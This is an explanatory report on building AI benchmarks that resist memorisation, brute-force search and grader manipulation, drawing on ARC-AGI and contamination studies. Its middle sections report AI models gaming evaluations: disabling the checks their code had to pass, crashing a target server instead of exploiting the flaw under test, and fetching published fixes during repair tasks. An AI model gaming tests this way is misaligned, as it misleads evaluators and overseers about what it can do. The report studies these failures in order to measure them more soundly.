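# Designing AI benchmarks that resist memorisation and brute-force search and stay hard to beat

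## What a benchmark score is supposed to show

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In the simplest kind, each task is a question, and a system's score is the percentage of its answers that match an answer key. GSM8K, a set of word problems in school arithmetic, works like this. When a task has many acceptable answers, the benchmark needs another way to judge them. A software repair benchmark, for instance, runs tests on the repaired program and counts the repair as correct if they pass. A verifier is anything a system or a grader can use to check whether an answer is right, and the simplest example is an answer key.

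People rarely care about the particular questions in a benchmark; they use the score to infer a broader ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks of language models and treated each as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about the phenomenon. Bowman and Dahl (2021) conceded in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that there is no general way to prove it; a designer can only strengthen the link between test and ability. Jo and Wilson (2025) add in *Position* that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes some theory of what capability is. Many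 designers do not justify the link between their test and the ability. Of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The inference also gets weaker as the claim gets broader. Suppose a system gets 160 of 200 arithmetic questions right. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, would call the resulting 80% its benchmark accuracy, which describes only those 200 questions. Its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy across the whole population of similar questions, has a wider margin of error because the 200 are only a sample. The claim that the system can reason goes further still, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) draws on validity theory to argue that more abstract inferences need stronger conditions, and so more evidence. Similarly, Bean and colleagues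 accept GSM8K as a generally valid measure of school mathematics but ask for more clarity before anyone uses it to measure logical reasoning.

### The system that sits the test

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights that turn an input text into an output text. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer. Training with automatic checks requires many checkable problems, as does a benchmark, so training and test material tend to look alike.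 Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while answering. It rises when a "reasoning" model writes out long intermediate steps before its answer, or when someone runs the model many times on one question. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line, passes back the tools' output, and trims the record when it grows too long.

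A score therefore measures a model and its harness together, and researchers disagree about how much the harness contributes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point to SWE-bench Pro, a software-repair benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in another. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives differences of up to 11 points for one model and 15 for another on the related SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that almost all such figures come from single runs. They tested seven models in three widely used harnesses, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did repeating a run. Yet one harness scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one model and 14 points above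 one of them with another model. The average effect among mature harnesses therefore looks small, but a reader cannot tell from a single score whether it is one of the exceptions.

### Three ways to a correct mark without the ability

A benchmark question might ask how many rolls remain after a baker fills 17 trays with 24 rolls each and gives away 36 rolls. The correct answer is 372. Giving that answer is supposed to show that a system can work out from the question that it must multiply and then subtract, and that it can do both.

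The system may instead have recalled the answer. If its training data contained the question and the answer "372", it needs no arithmetic. If the question were changed from 17 trays to 19, the right answer would be 420, but a system that relies on recall would still produce 372. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92%, one by reasoning and the other by having seen the answer key. Their scores alone don't show which student reasoned, and with an AI system the examiner usually cannot inspect the training data either. Recall has probably inflated scores on GSM8K, since Bean and colleagues cite significant drops in performance on a fresh set of similar questions. They regard contamination, the presence of test material in training data, as likely even when developers act in good faith.

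A system with tools can also look up the answer during the test. The models had web access in early runs of Liu and Han's experiment, and in 71% of trials with two model families they fetched the published fix for the fault they were supposed to repair. Liu and Han threw those runs out and cut the network connection.

A system can also find the right answer by search. If it may submit as many answers as it likes and learns each time whether it was right, it can try 0, 1, 2 and so on, and reach 372 on its 373rd attempt without doing any arithmetic. Repeated attempts also help a system that guesses less blindly. If each independent attempt has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, a quantity known as pass@k. A system that is right one time in twenty has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. Older game-playing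 tests allowed search on a vast scale. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds puzzle tests for AI, says in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* that popular video games permit brute-force methods with billions of simulations.

Whether search undermines a benchmark score depends on what the score is supposed to show. A programmer who has a complete set of tests can reasonably let a machine try a thousand programs and keep one that passes, because the tests are available in real work as well as in the benchmark. But someone who wants to know how many rolls remain has no answer key to check guesses against. Even when real tests are available, passing them only shows that a program works on the cases they cover. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a language model proposed programs for graphics chips, and a loop kept a new program only if it beat the current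 one on a known set of configurations. When the researchers ran the winning programs on configurations not used in the search, 30% of the gains failed to carry over. Some programs had a highly tuned branch for the exact values in the test and a slow or incorrect branch for everything else. The researchers attribute this to the selection alone, since the loop kept whatever scored well.

Finally, a system can satisfy the grader without solving the task. Suppose the grading program accepts any response that contains "372". A response that lists every whole number from 1 to 1,000 would be marked correct. A system that can edit the answer key could also change the entry to 0 and then answer "0". Angulo and colleagues distinguish this from contamination, which changes what the system knows about the answer, whereas these tricks change what the scorer does with an answer that is already fixed.

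In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the test records of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On software repair tasks, some models had disabled the checks that their code was supposed to pass. On an internal security benchmark, some had crashed the target server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the weakness under test, and they succeeded this way in at least 4.8% of the records. On SWE-bench Verified, Hamin and Edelman put successes from looked-up solutions at a minimum of 0.1%. Liu and Han's figure of 71% for the same benchmark is far higher, but it counts lookups of any kind, not only those that produced a success. The two figures also come from different models and set-ups, so neither can be used as a general rate of cheating.

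### Saturation

A benchmark can also stop being useful even if systems take no shortcuts. It is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. In practice, the maximum is often below 100%, because answer keys contain errors and some questions have no single right answer. Improvements near the maximum are also harder to detect. Bowman and Dahl note that a rise from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors as a rise from 80% to 81%, but takes about a hundred times as many test questions to detect reliably.

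In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation with an index that approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio R, and the index is exp(−R²). To stop very large tests from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n. On a test of 400 questions where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%, the index is about 0.95. If the fifth-best scores 82%, the index falls to about 0.40.

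Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. The index measures only how closely the leading models' scores cluster, so it can be high even when those scores are low. Akhtar and colleagues use the word stagnation only for that case, in which a new method may separate the models again. They also stress that saturation can be good news. If the test was valid and the leading models reached top scores by doing what it was meant to measure, they have learned the task, and the designer should move on to another.

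### Hard for people, or hard only for machines

Some designers who want a test to last choose tasks that are also hard for people, such as specialist-written exams like Humanity's Last Exam, or problems that nobody has solved. Others choose tasks that ordinary people can do and machines cannot. One example is ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzle and game tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Kamradt contrasts it with tests built from "Ph.D.-plus-plus" problems. His foundation gave ARC-AGI's second version to 400 people, who scored 66% on average. He says that when the answers of five to ten people are pooled, every question has at least one correct answer.

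If a system did not rely on recall, a high score on a specialist exam shows that it can produce answers few people could. That is useful to know for anyone who wants it to do specialist work. But recall is unusually hard to rule out on these exams. Angulo and colleagues observe that in fields such as genomics or law, the facts behind a question must usually be public before anyone can write it, so the source may be in the training data even if the question has been kept secret. Tests made of unsolved problems avoid this difficulty because there is no known answer to leak. A low score on either kind of test is weak evidence of what machines lack compared with people, since most people would fail too.

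On puzzles that ordinary people can solve without specialist knowledge, a low score is much more informative than a high one, because it shows that the machine lacks some ability that people have. Kamradt says that the first ARC-AGI test measures learning within a narrow domain and that passing it would not amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the full breadth of human ability. One of his definitions of AGI is the point at which nobody can come up with problems that people can do and AI cannot. By that standard, any one test of this kind is provisional, since people may still find other such problems after machines pass it.

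Neither policy lets a designer predict what machines will find hard. NIST used the results of 22 language models to estimate the difficulty of the questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions. Its estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned, though NIST acknowledges that the labels may be poor even for people. Designers therefore test questions on current models and keep the ones the models get wrong, but Bowman and Dahl warn that failure by today's models is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark.

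### What "adversarially robust" means for a benchmark

A benchmark's difficulty and its trustworthiness are separate properties. An easy test can be sound, and a very hard one is worthless if its answers are on the internet and the system being tested can search the web. This report calls a benchmark adversarially robust if its score still measures what it was meant to measure when developers and models are trying to raise it. (Machine-learning researchers also use the phrase for models that withstand inputs altered to fool them.) NIST says that tasks and scoring functions must capture what the evaluator intends and resist subversion by the models under evaluation.

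Developers can make a benchmark score less meaningful without intending to cheat. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) compares the problem to teaching to the test. Once a benchmark has influence, developers optimise for it, directly or indirectly, and the score may then reflect familiarity with the format. Bean and colleagues describe a slower version, in which researchers keep whichever new methods do well on a popular benchmark until the methods fit that benchmark in particular.

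Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a sharper criterion in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*: a score supports a claim about a capability only while that capability remains necessary for success. To measure how far a benchmark falls short of this, they take the score a system gets on a task with a shortcut and subtract the score it gets without one. For the baker's question, a system that cannot do arithmetic but lists every number up to 1,000 scores 1 with the shortcut and 0 without it, a gap of 1. In their audit of 15 benchmarks for AI agents, the gaps they could calculate ran from 0.45 to 1.00. These gaps come from cases where the auditors had found a shortcut and had a score to compare it with, so they indicate how large the distortion can get but not how often it happens.

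Robustness in this sense also depends on what the tested model can do. Angulo and colleagues argue that a benchmark's validity declines as AI agents improve, whatever its original design. A model that can only type a reply can't tamper with the baker's question, but if the same model has a command line on the computer that holds the answer key, the designer also has to keep it from reaching the key.

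## Measuring how efficiently a system learns something new

A system can score well on a benchmark without recalling answers, searching blindly or fooling the grader, and still not be very intelligent. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a fixed task without making it any better at learning. They can build in their own knowledge of the task, or supply so much training data that nearly every test situation resembles one the system has met before. One chess program may contain a library of openings that its programmers compiled, and another may have played millions of practice games against itself. Both might beat a grandmaster, but neither could learn draughts from a few minutes of explanation, as the grandmaster could. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the foundation's account of its own tests, says that such developers can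 "buy" skill, which masks how well the system generalises.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. This efficiency is relative to the system's priors (what it knows before it meets the task) and its experience (the relevant information it receives while learning). It also depends on generalisation difficulty, which is how far the test differs from the training. By this definition, a person who plays draughts fairly well after one afternoon may be showing more intelligence than a program that plays perfectly after a million games.

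### The formula

Chollet imagines a learning system, IS, that trains on a task and then produces a program to carry the task out. The curriculum is the sequence of situations and feedback that the system meets in training. In slightly simplified notation, the system's intelligence is

I = Avg_T [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C ( P_C · GD / (P + E) ) ]

where

- Avg_T is the average over all tasks T in a chosen scope, such as "board games" or "everything people can learn";
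- ω_T is the value that whoever applies the measure places on skill at task T;
- θ_T is the level of skill that counts as sufficient;
- Σ_C is a sum over every curriculum C that brings the system to that level;
- P_C is the probability of curriculum C;
- GD is the generalisation difficulty of the task for this system after curriculum C;
- P is the system's priors for the task;
- E is the experience it gains from curriculum C.

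To define GD, P and E, Chollet uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Write H(x) for that length, and H(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that produces x with the help of y. Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches skill θ_T at the task, TrainSol the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, IS₀ the system before training, and IS_t the system at training step t. Then

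GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

P = [ H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀) ] / H(Sol)

E = Σ_t [ H(Sol | IS_t) − H(Sol | IS_t, data_t) ] / H(Sol)

P is the share of the solution that the untrained system already contains. E is the information about the solution that the data offer and the system still lacks at each step, added up over all steps. GD is the share of the solution that neither the starting system nor the best training solution supplies. Chollet describes GD as the share that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the share left unexplained, which is the quantity his argument depends on. If the test calls for exactly the behaviour that worked in training, GD is close to 0, and success adds almost nothing to the score.

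Suppose that the shortest program reaching 80% skill at some task is 1,000 bits long. A quick learner and a slow learner each start with 100 of those bits. Their curriculum is the same batch of examples shown ten times, and it contains 300 bits that neither of them has. The quick learner absorbs all 300 at the first showing and gets nothing new from the other nine, so its experience is 300/1,000, or 0.30. The slow learner absorbs 30 bits at each showing. It is therefore missing 300 of the batch's bits at the first showing, 270 at the second and so on down to 30 at the tenth. These add up to 1,650 bits, so its experience is 1.65. For both learners, 600 bits of the solution lie beyond the priors and the training, so GD is 0.60. A third system has 900 bits of the solution programmed in from the start, including everything in the batch. Let ω_T and P_C both be 1.

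| | Quick learner | Slow learner | Pre-programmed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill reached (θ_T) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Priors (P) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Experience (E) | 0.30 | 1.65 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| θ_T · GD / (P + E) | 1.20 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

All three systems would score 80% on an ordinary benchmark. The quick learner scores more than four times as high as the slow one under Chollet's formula, because the slow one needed to see the same information repeatedly. Chollet makes the same point by comparing learners that need 10 and 100 steps.

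Real systems also reach similar scores after learning from very different amounts of data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small neural network from scratch for an hour and a half on about a thousand ARC-AGI puzzles and nothing else. It solved 44% of a public set from the first ARC-AGI test. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report 41.8% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that had learned from a vast body of text. The two figures can't be used to rank the systems, because they come from different sets of puzzles and the public set may be easier. They also don't show that o4-mini learned from far more data.

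Built-in knowledge can also take the place of experience. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that searches for short rules using hand-written detectors for basic visual patterns. It solved 13.33% of a public set from the harder second ARC-AGI test. On Chollet's account, the people who wrote the detectors deserve some of the credit for that result.

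### Developer-aware generalisation

Machine-learning researchers usually say that a system generalises if it handles cases that were not in its training data. Chollet calls this system-centric generalisation and thinks it too weak, because the developer may have seen such cases and prepared the system for them. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. For example, a programmer can watch someone play a new game and then write a program that contains a strategy for it. The game is new to the program, so the program passes the system-centric test, even though the programmer did the learning. The definition of GD therefore includes the starting system, IS₀, so that anything developers put into it lowers the difficulty the system gets credit for.

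Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. An image classifier that recognises new photographs of cats generalises locally, within one task whose range of variation is known. A household robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would generalise broadly, since it would have to handle situations nobody had foreseen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new kinds of task that share only abstract features with earlier ones. People do this, and Chollet wants tests to target it using tasks that people can learn.

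The ARC Prize Foundation later applied developer-aware generalisation to its rankings. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on its set of unfamiliar games, the foundation said that its official leaderboard would concentrate on systems nobody had specially prepared for the test. It compared them to a person walking into its testing centre for the first time. To see how much preparation could matter, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the games, then tried the harnesses on others. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with one of the harnesses. On BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

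The foundation concluded that gains from a hand-built harness do not carry over to unseen games. Its own example only partly supports this. The harness helped a great deal with TR87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had been asked to work on, but it did not help at all with another game they had not targeted.

### Core knowledge

Chollet concedes that it is "generally impractical" to measure a system's priors exactly. The alternative is to write tasks for which people and machines need the same small set of priors, and to state openly what those are. Chollet took the set from the theory of core knowledge, which the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others put forward to describe what people know at birth or pick up very early with little teaching. For the original ARC puzzles it comprises the following:

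- objects hold together, persist when something hides them, and affect one another by contact;
- some objects are agents that pursue goals;
- small collections can be counted, compared and sorted;
- shapes have simple geometry, such as lines, symmetry, rotation, and an inside and an outside.

ARC-AGI-3 adds basic physics, including gravity, momentum and bouncing. It excludes numerals, letters, recognisable pictures such as a flower or a key, and conventions such as green for "go". Anyone who has played video games would see a key and know to look for a lock, so the task would test what the player had learned elsewhere. ARC Prize excludes language for the same reason, because a task in written English would favour people who know English and machines trained on a great deal of it.

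Some evidence suggests that the restriction works, at least among people. Chollet and colleagues asked the people who tried out ARC-AGI-2 about their occupation, programming skill, mathematics and experience with puzzles. None of these had a clear, statistically significant relationship with performance, which suggests that specialist training helps little. However, all the participants were adults who had spent years looking at screens and diagrams, and comparing them with one another cannot show how much that shared background helped.

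### A grid puzzle, step by step

In an ARC-AGI grid puzzle, the test-taker must work out an unstated rule from a few examples, usually two to five, and apply it to one or more new input grids. Each example pairs an input grid with its output grid. A grid has up to 30 × 30 cells, each in one of ten colours. The test-taker must choose the size of the output grid and fill in every cell, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

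The following puzzle is of a kind that Chollet included in the original collection. The first input shows three red crosses and one blue ring, and the output is a small grid containing one red cross. The rule could be "copy the cross", "copy the red shape", "copy whatever is not blue" or "copy the most common shape". The second input has two blue crosses and four green rings, and the output is a green ring. This rules out "copy the cross" and "copy the red shape", but "copy whatever is not blue" still fits. In the third pair, the input has three blue T-shapes and two red crosses, and the output is one blue T-shape. This rules out "copy whatever is not blue" and leaves "copy the most common shape" as the simplest rule that fits all three pairs. The test input contains two red rings, two green crosses and three yellow corners, so the answer is a small grid with one yellow corner.

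Solving this puzzle takes an understanding of objects, shapes and counting, which are all core knowledge. With only three examples, a system has little experience of the rule and far too little data to learn it by statistical training on this puzzle alone. The next puzzle has a different rule, so "copy the most common shape" doesn't help solve it.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the rules more intricate. In one puzzle, the test-taker must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and put each into the hole of the same shape inside the frame. In others, each step depends on the previous step's result, or something in the grid changes how the rule applies. Chollet and colleagues wanted puzzles that combine known ideas in new ways, since many of the original puzzles needed only a single operation, such as "objects fall down".

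### Games without instructions

In a grid puzzle, all the relevant information is on the page. The ARC-AGI-3 games make the player find it. The foundation's report lists four abilities that the games are meant to test:

- exploration, which is getting information by acting;
- modelling, which is turning observations into an account of how the game works that can predict what happens next;
- goal-setting, which is working out what to aim for when nobody has said;
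- planning and execution, which is choosing a series of actions and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

The screen, or frame, is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 possible colours. Each game uses some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any one cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes give no advantage. The games come with no instructions. At launch, AI systems were told in their prompt that they were playing a game and that their goal was to win, but not what counted as winning. Each game's public name is a four-character code, because a descriptive title might give away the idea.

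The design rules call for at least six levels per game. The first is a tutorial that shows the player the basic interaction without any text, and it is made easy enough that even random key presses sometimes succeed. Each game must also have several mechanics (rules about how things behave), and later levels combine what the player has learned earlier. The designers consider it a flaw for a game to have only one mechanic and get harder just by getting bigger. A person should be able to finish a game within about 20 minutes.

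The game tu93 shows how this builds up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer would press keys to see what moves, notice that some squares block the way, guess which spot is the exit, and plan a route there. Later, the route has to allow for guards, and then for where moving patrols will be several turns ahead. In a set-up that let it write code, the AI model GPT-6 Astra went through much the same stages. It wrote a maze solver, then a program for the combat rules, then one for the patrols and another that checked its predictions against the screen.

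### Testing whether two games are really different

A new game is of little use for measuring learning efficiency if it is an old one with different colours. For ARC-AGI-2, reviewers compared puzzles side by side and marked two as redundant if they judged that one program would probably solve both. The ARC-AGI-3 team used a measurable test instead. They regarded two games as probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs joined end to end.

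Suppose the separate solutions to two games are 500 lines each, or 1,000 lines together. The games are too similar if one program of 500 lines or fewer solves both. If they share only 150 lines of movement code, a joint program needs 850 lines, a saving of 15%, and the pair passes. The test comes from the formula, which measures the information in a solution by the length of the shortest program. If the solution to one game makes the solution to the next much shorter, a system that has learned the first game has less to learn in the second.

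The threshold is very lenient, however. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for either game. If the two separate programs are already as short as possible, a joint program can save 50% only when they are equally long and one program of that length solves both games. Real programs are somewhat longer than necessary, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but the test still mainly catches near-duplicates. Two games could share 40% of their combined code and pass. The test also compares the new games only with each other. To keep them unlike existing video games, which models may know from their training data, the designers relied on a general rule against resemblance.

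### Objections and replies

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given result. For a task like driving a car, nobody knows even roughly what the shortest adequate program is. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), which adopts the definition, notes that researchers can quantify its terms in different ways, and different choices could rank the same systems differently. Chollet uses the formula to guide test design, limiting priors and experience instead of measuring them. This is reasonable, but the resulting scores are not values of I. Chollet also acknowledges that ARC has no measure of generalisation difficulty for its puzzles and that there is no evidence its scores predict anything else.

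ARC-AGI-3 goes a little further by counting a player's actions, which ARC Prize treats as a measure of how much experience of a game the player needed. The count leaves out what a model learned beforehand from millions of documents or practice puzzles, although the formula includes that learning as part of the priors. The designers have to rely on the novelty of the games to make that earlier learning irrelevant.

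Another objection is that core knowledge is human knowledge, so the tests reward machines for resembling people. Chollet agrees but defends the choice. No learning method does better than any other when averaged over every conceivable problem, so a claim about intelligence only makes sense for some range of problems, and people care about the human range. He considers human ability specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map but bad at finding the longest one, although the two problems look similar. ARC Prize adds that the human mind is the only known example of general intelligence.

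This reply justifies comparing machines with people, but the comparison may still be unfair. A person sees a picture, whereas a language model may receive the same frame as thousands of numbers. The foundation argues that this format isn't what holds models back, because the same model succeeded through the same interface when given the right harness. But that harness also let the model run code to extract and transform earlier frames, which may have made the numbers easier to handle. The model's success shows that the frames contained enough information, but we still don't know how much the format hindered the model without that help.

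The broadest objection is that coloured grids and small closed games are a narrow sample of what "general" ability would cover. *On “On the Measure of Intelligence” by F. Chollet (2019)* (2020), a researcher's commentary, remarks that games are an artificial subset of the challenges people face, and that solving each game separately need not lead to anything broader. The remark is about how AI research moves from one famous game to the next, but it also applies to ARC-AGI-3. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker doubts that efficient learning is all that people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but grants that it is one sign of it.

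OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, did badly on these games. The games therefore measured something that success in mathematics did not guarantee, but the scores also depended partly on the test set-up. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

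By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the semi-private games under similar settings. ARC Prize called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call it AGI. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that a player who has worked out both has nothing left to discover, which is seldom true of problems outside games.

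## Keeping test answers out of training

A task that is new to one model may be familiar to the next, because developers keep collecting fresh training data. Contamination usually starts when researchers publish a test for others to use and people repost its questions in code repositories, tutorials and forum threads. Developers then collect these questions along with other text from the web.

Exact copies of test questions are the easiest to find. Before OpenAI published GPT-4's scores in 2023, it took three random 50-character strings from each question and searched the training data for them. It found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of language tasks, had accidentally been included in the training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results.

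A search for matching text misses paraphrases. The baker's 17 trays of 24 rolls could become 17 batches of two dozen buns, and the 36 rolls given away could become three dozen donated. The two versions share no long string of text, but the answer to both is 372. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Shuo Yang and colleagues reworded the questions of several public tests and trained a fairly small model, with 13 billion weights, on them. The model then scored about as well as GPT-4 on those tests, and the usual overlap checks did not catch the reworded questions.

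Training data can also contain thousands of generated problems about trays, crates and shelves that aren't versions of the baker's question but have the same structure. Training on them is a good way to learn school arithmetic. It undermines only tests meant to show how a system handles unfamiliar problems.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random code that designers put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. Outsiders can also test whether a model outputs the code. If it does, the code must have been in the model's training data, because nobody could guess it.

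BIG-bench included a canary string, but parts of the benchmark still ended up in GPT-4's training data. A canary string keeps questions out of training only if developers filter for it, and it protects only the copies that include it. Someone who pastes a question into a forum post will probably leave the string out, and a paraphrase or translation won't include it. Testing whether a model can recite the string also gives only weak evidence about any particular score. A model that can recite it may have learned it from a web page about canary strings, without seeing any test questions. If a model can't recite it, its developer may have removed the string and kept the questions.

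### Fresh and regenerated questions

A model can't have memorised a question that nobody had written when its training ended. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore collects problems from programming contests and records when each one was published, so that evaluators can count only those published after a given model's training ended. Its first 400 problems dated from May 2023 to May 2024. On problems from the contest site LeetCode, DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on those published from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones, which suggests that the earlier problems had been in their training data. Some other models scored fairly steadily across the whole period, so the drop probably wasn't just due to the newer problems being harder.

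Testing a model only on questions dated after its training cut-off is less reliable than it looks. Developers may keep training a model after the cut-off date they announce. A new question may also closely resemble an older one. Soon after the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos found close versions of some of its questions on older web pages. Each question also stays fresh only until people publish and discuss it, so designers need a constant supply of new ones.

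A model may also do worse on newer questions because they are harder. *MathArena*, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues published in 2025, checks for this by comparing models with human contestants. If people find two years' contests about equally hard and a model does far better on the older one, contamination is a likely explanation. *MathArena* reports strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME.

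Designers who can't wait for new contests can write a second test that closely matches the first. In 2024, Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems. They matched it to GSM8K on how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were. In the final version of their paper, some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to drop further, as one would expect if they had memorised some of it. But the leading models of the time lost very little, so recall could not explain most of their success.

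Changing the details of old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and produced 50 versions of each. In the baker's question, the numbers 17, 24 and 36 would become *x*, *y* and *z*, and the answer would become *xy* − *z*. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but so would new numbers that make the arithmetic harder.

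In another version, the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but did not change the answer, such as a note that five of the rolls were smaller than usual. Scores fell by up to 65%, often because models used the irrelevant number in their calculations. The drop shows that the models were easily distracted, which is a serious weakness, but it is weak evidence of whether they had seen the original questions.

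A more direct test is to give a model part of a question and see whether it can complete it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, published in 2025, Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a public set of mathematics problems. The model produced the rest word for word for just over half of them. It could not do this for any question in a set released after the model. The contamination had also misled other researchers, who had found that the model improved on MATH-500 even when they rewarded it at random during further training. Wu and colleagues found that only correct rewards gave a steady improvement on newly generated calculations.

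Regenerated questions eventually fail because developers can produce endless versions from a template as easily as evaluators can. A model trained on enough of these versions no longer needs to remember the answer 372, because it has learned the formula *xy* − *z*.

### Practising for hidden tasks

Benchmark designers can instead keep the test questions unpublished. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how the second ARC-AGI test did this. It had 120 private puzzles for the ARC Prize Foundation's competition and 120 semi-private puzzles, which the foundation sent over the internet to companies' models. The private puzzles were better protected because competitors submit a program that runs without an internet connection. But companies do not hand over their leading models, so the foundation could not test those models on the private puzzles.

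Even if nobody ever sees the hidden puzzles, a developer can practise for them when the public ones come from the same range. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a simple loop is enough:

1. Ask a model to generate more puzzles like the public ones.
2. Have it solve them, writing out its reasoning.
3. Check the solutions with a reliable verifier.
4. Train the model on the reasoning it produced, then repeat.

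The foundation says this can scale to millions of puzzles. Nearly every hidden puzzle would then resemble one the model had trained on, so the puzzle's generalisation difficulty would be close to zero. Puzzles with answers that a program can check are especially vulnerable, because the developer does not need people to mark the model's answers during training.

Competitors have openly trained their models on generated puzzles. The team NVARC won the foundation's 2025 competition with 24% on the private puzzles. It combined generated training data with further training of a small model during the test, so its score doesn't show how much the generated puzzles contributed.

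The foundation believes that leading commercial models had similar practice, deliberately or not. Its main published evidence concerns Google's reasoning model Gemini 3 Deep Think and first appeared in ARC Prize (2025), an analysis of that year's results. ARC puzzles are stored as grids of digits, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a colour. The foundation's prompt contained the digits but did not mention ARC or any colours, yet Gemini wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both pairs match ARC's colour code. Matching the ten ARC colours to digits at random would get both right about once in 90 attempts.

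So Gemini had almost certainly learned from ARC material and recognised the format. This did not break the rules, since the public puzzles had been online since 2019 and the foundation published them partly so that systems could learn from them. Gemini could have learned the colour code from those puzzles or from other people's programs for solving them, and knowing that 3 means green does not reveal a puzzle's rule. The quotation is not evidence that the hidden puzzles leaked or that Google ran the loop of generating and solving.

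Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the practice was accidental or intentional, or measure how much it helped. One way to test how much it helped would be to reassign the digits at random and see whether the model's score drops. The loop may plausibly explain part of the rise in ARC scores, but the colour codes alone don't prove that it does.

### Making the hidden tasks different

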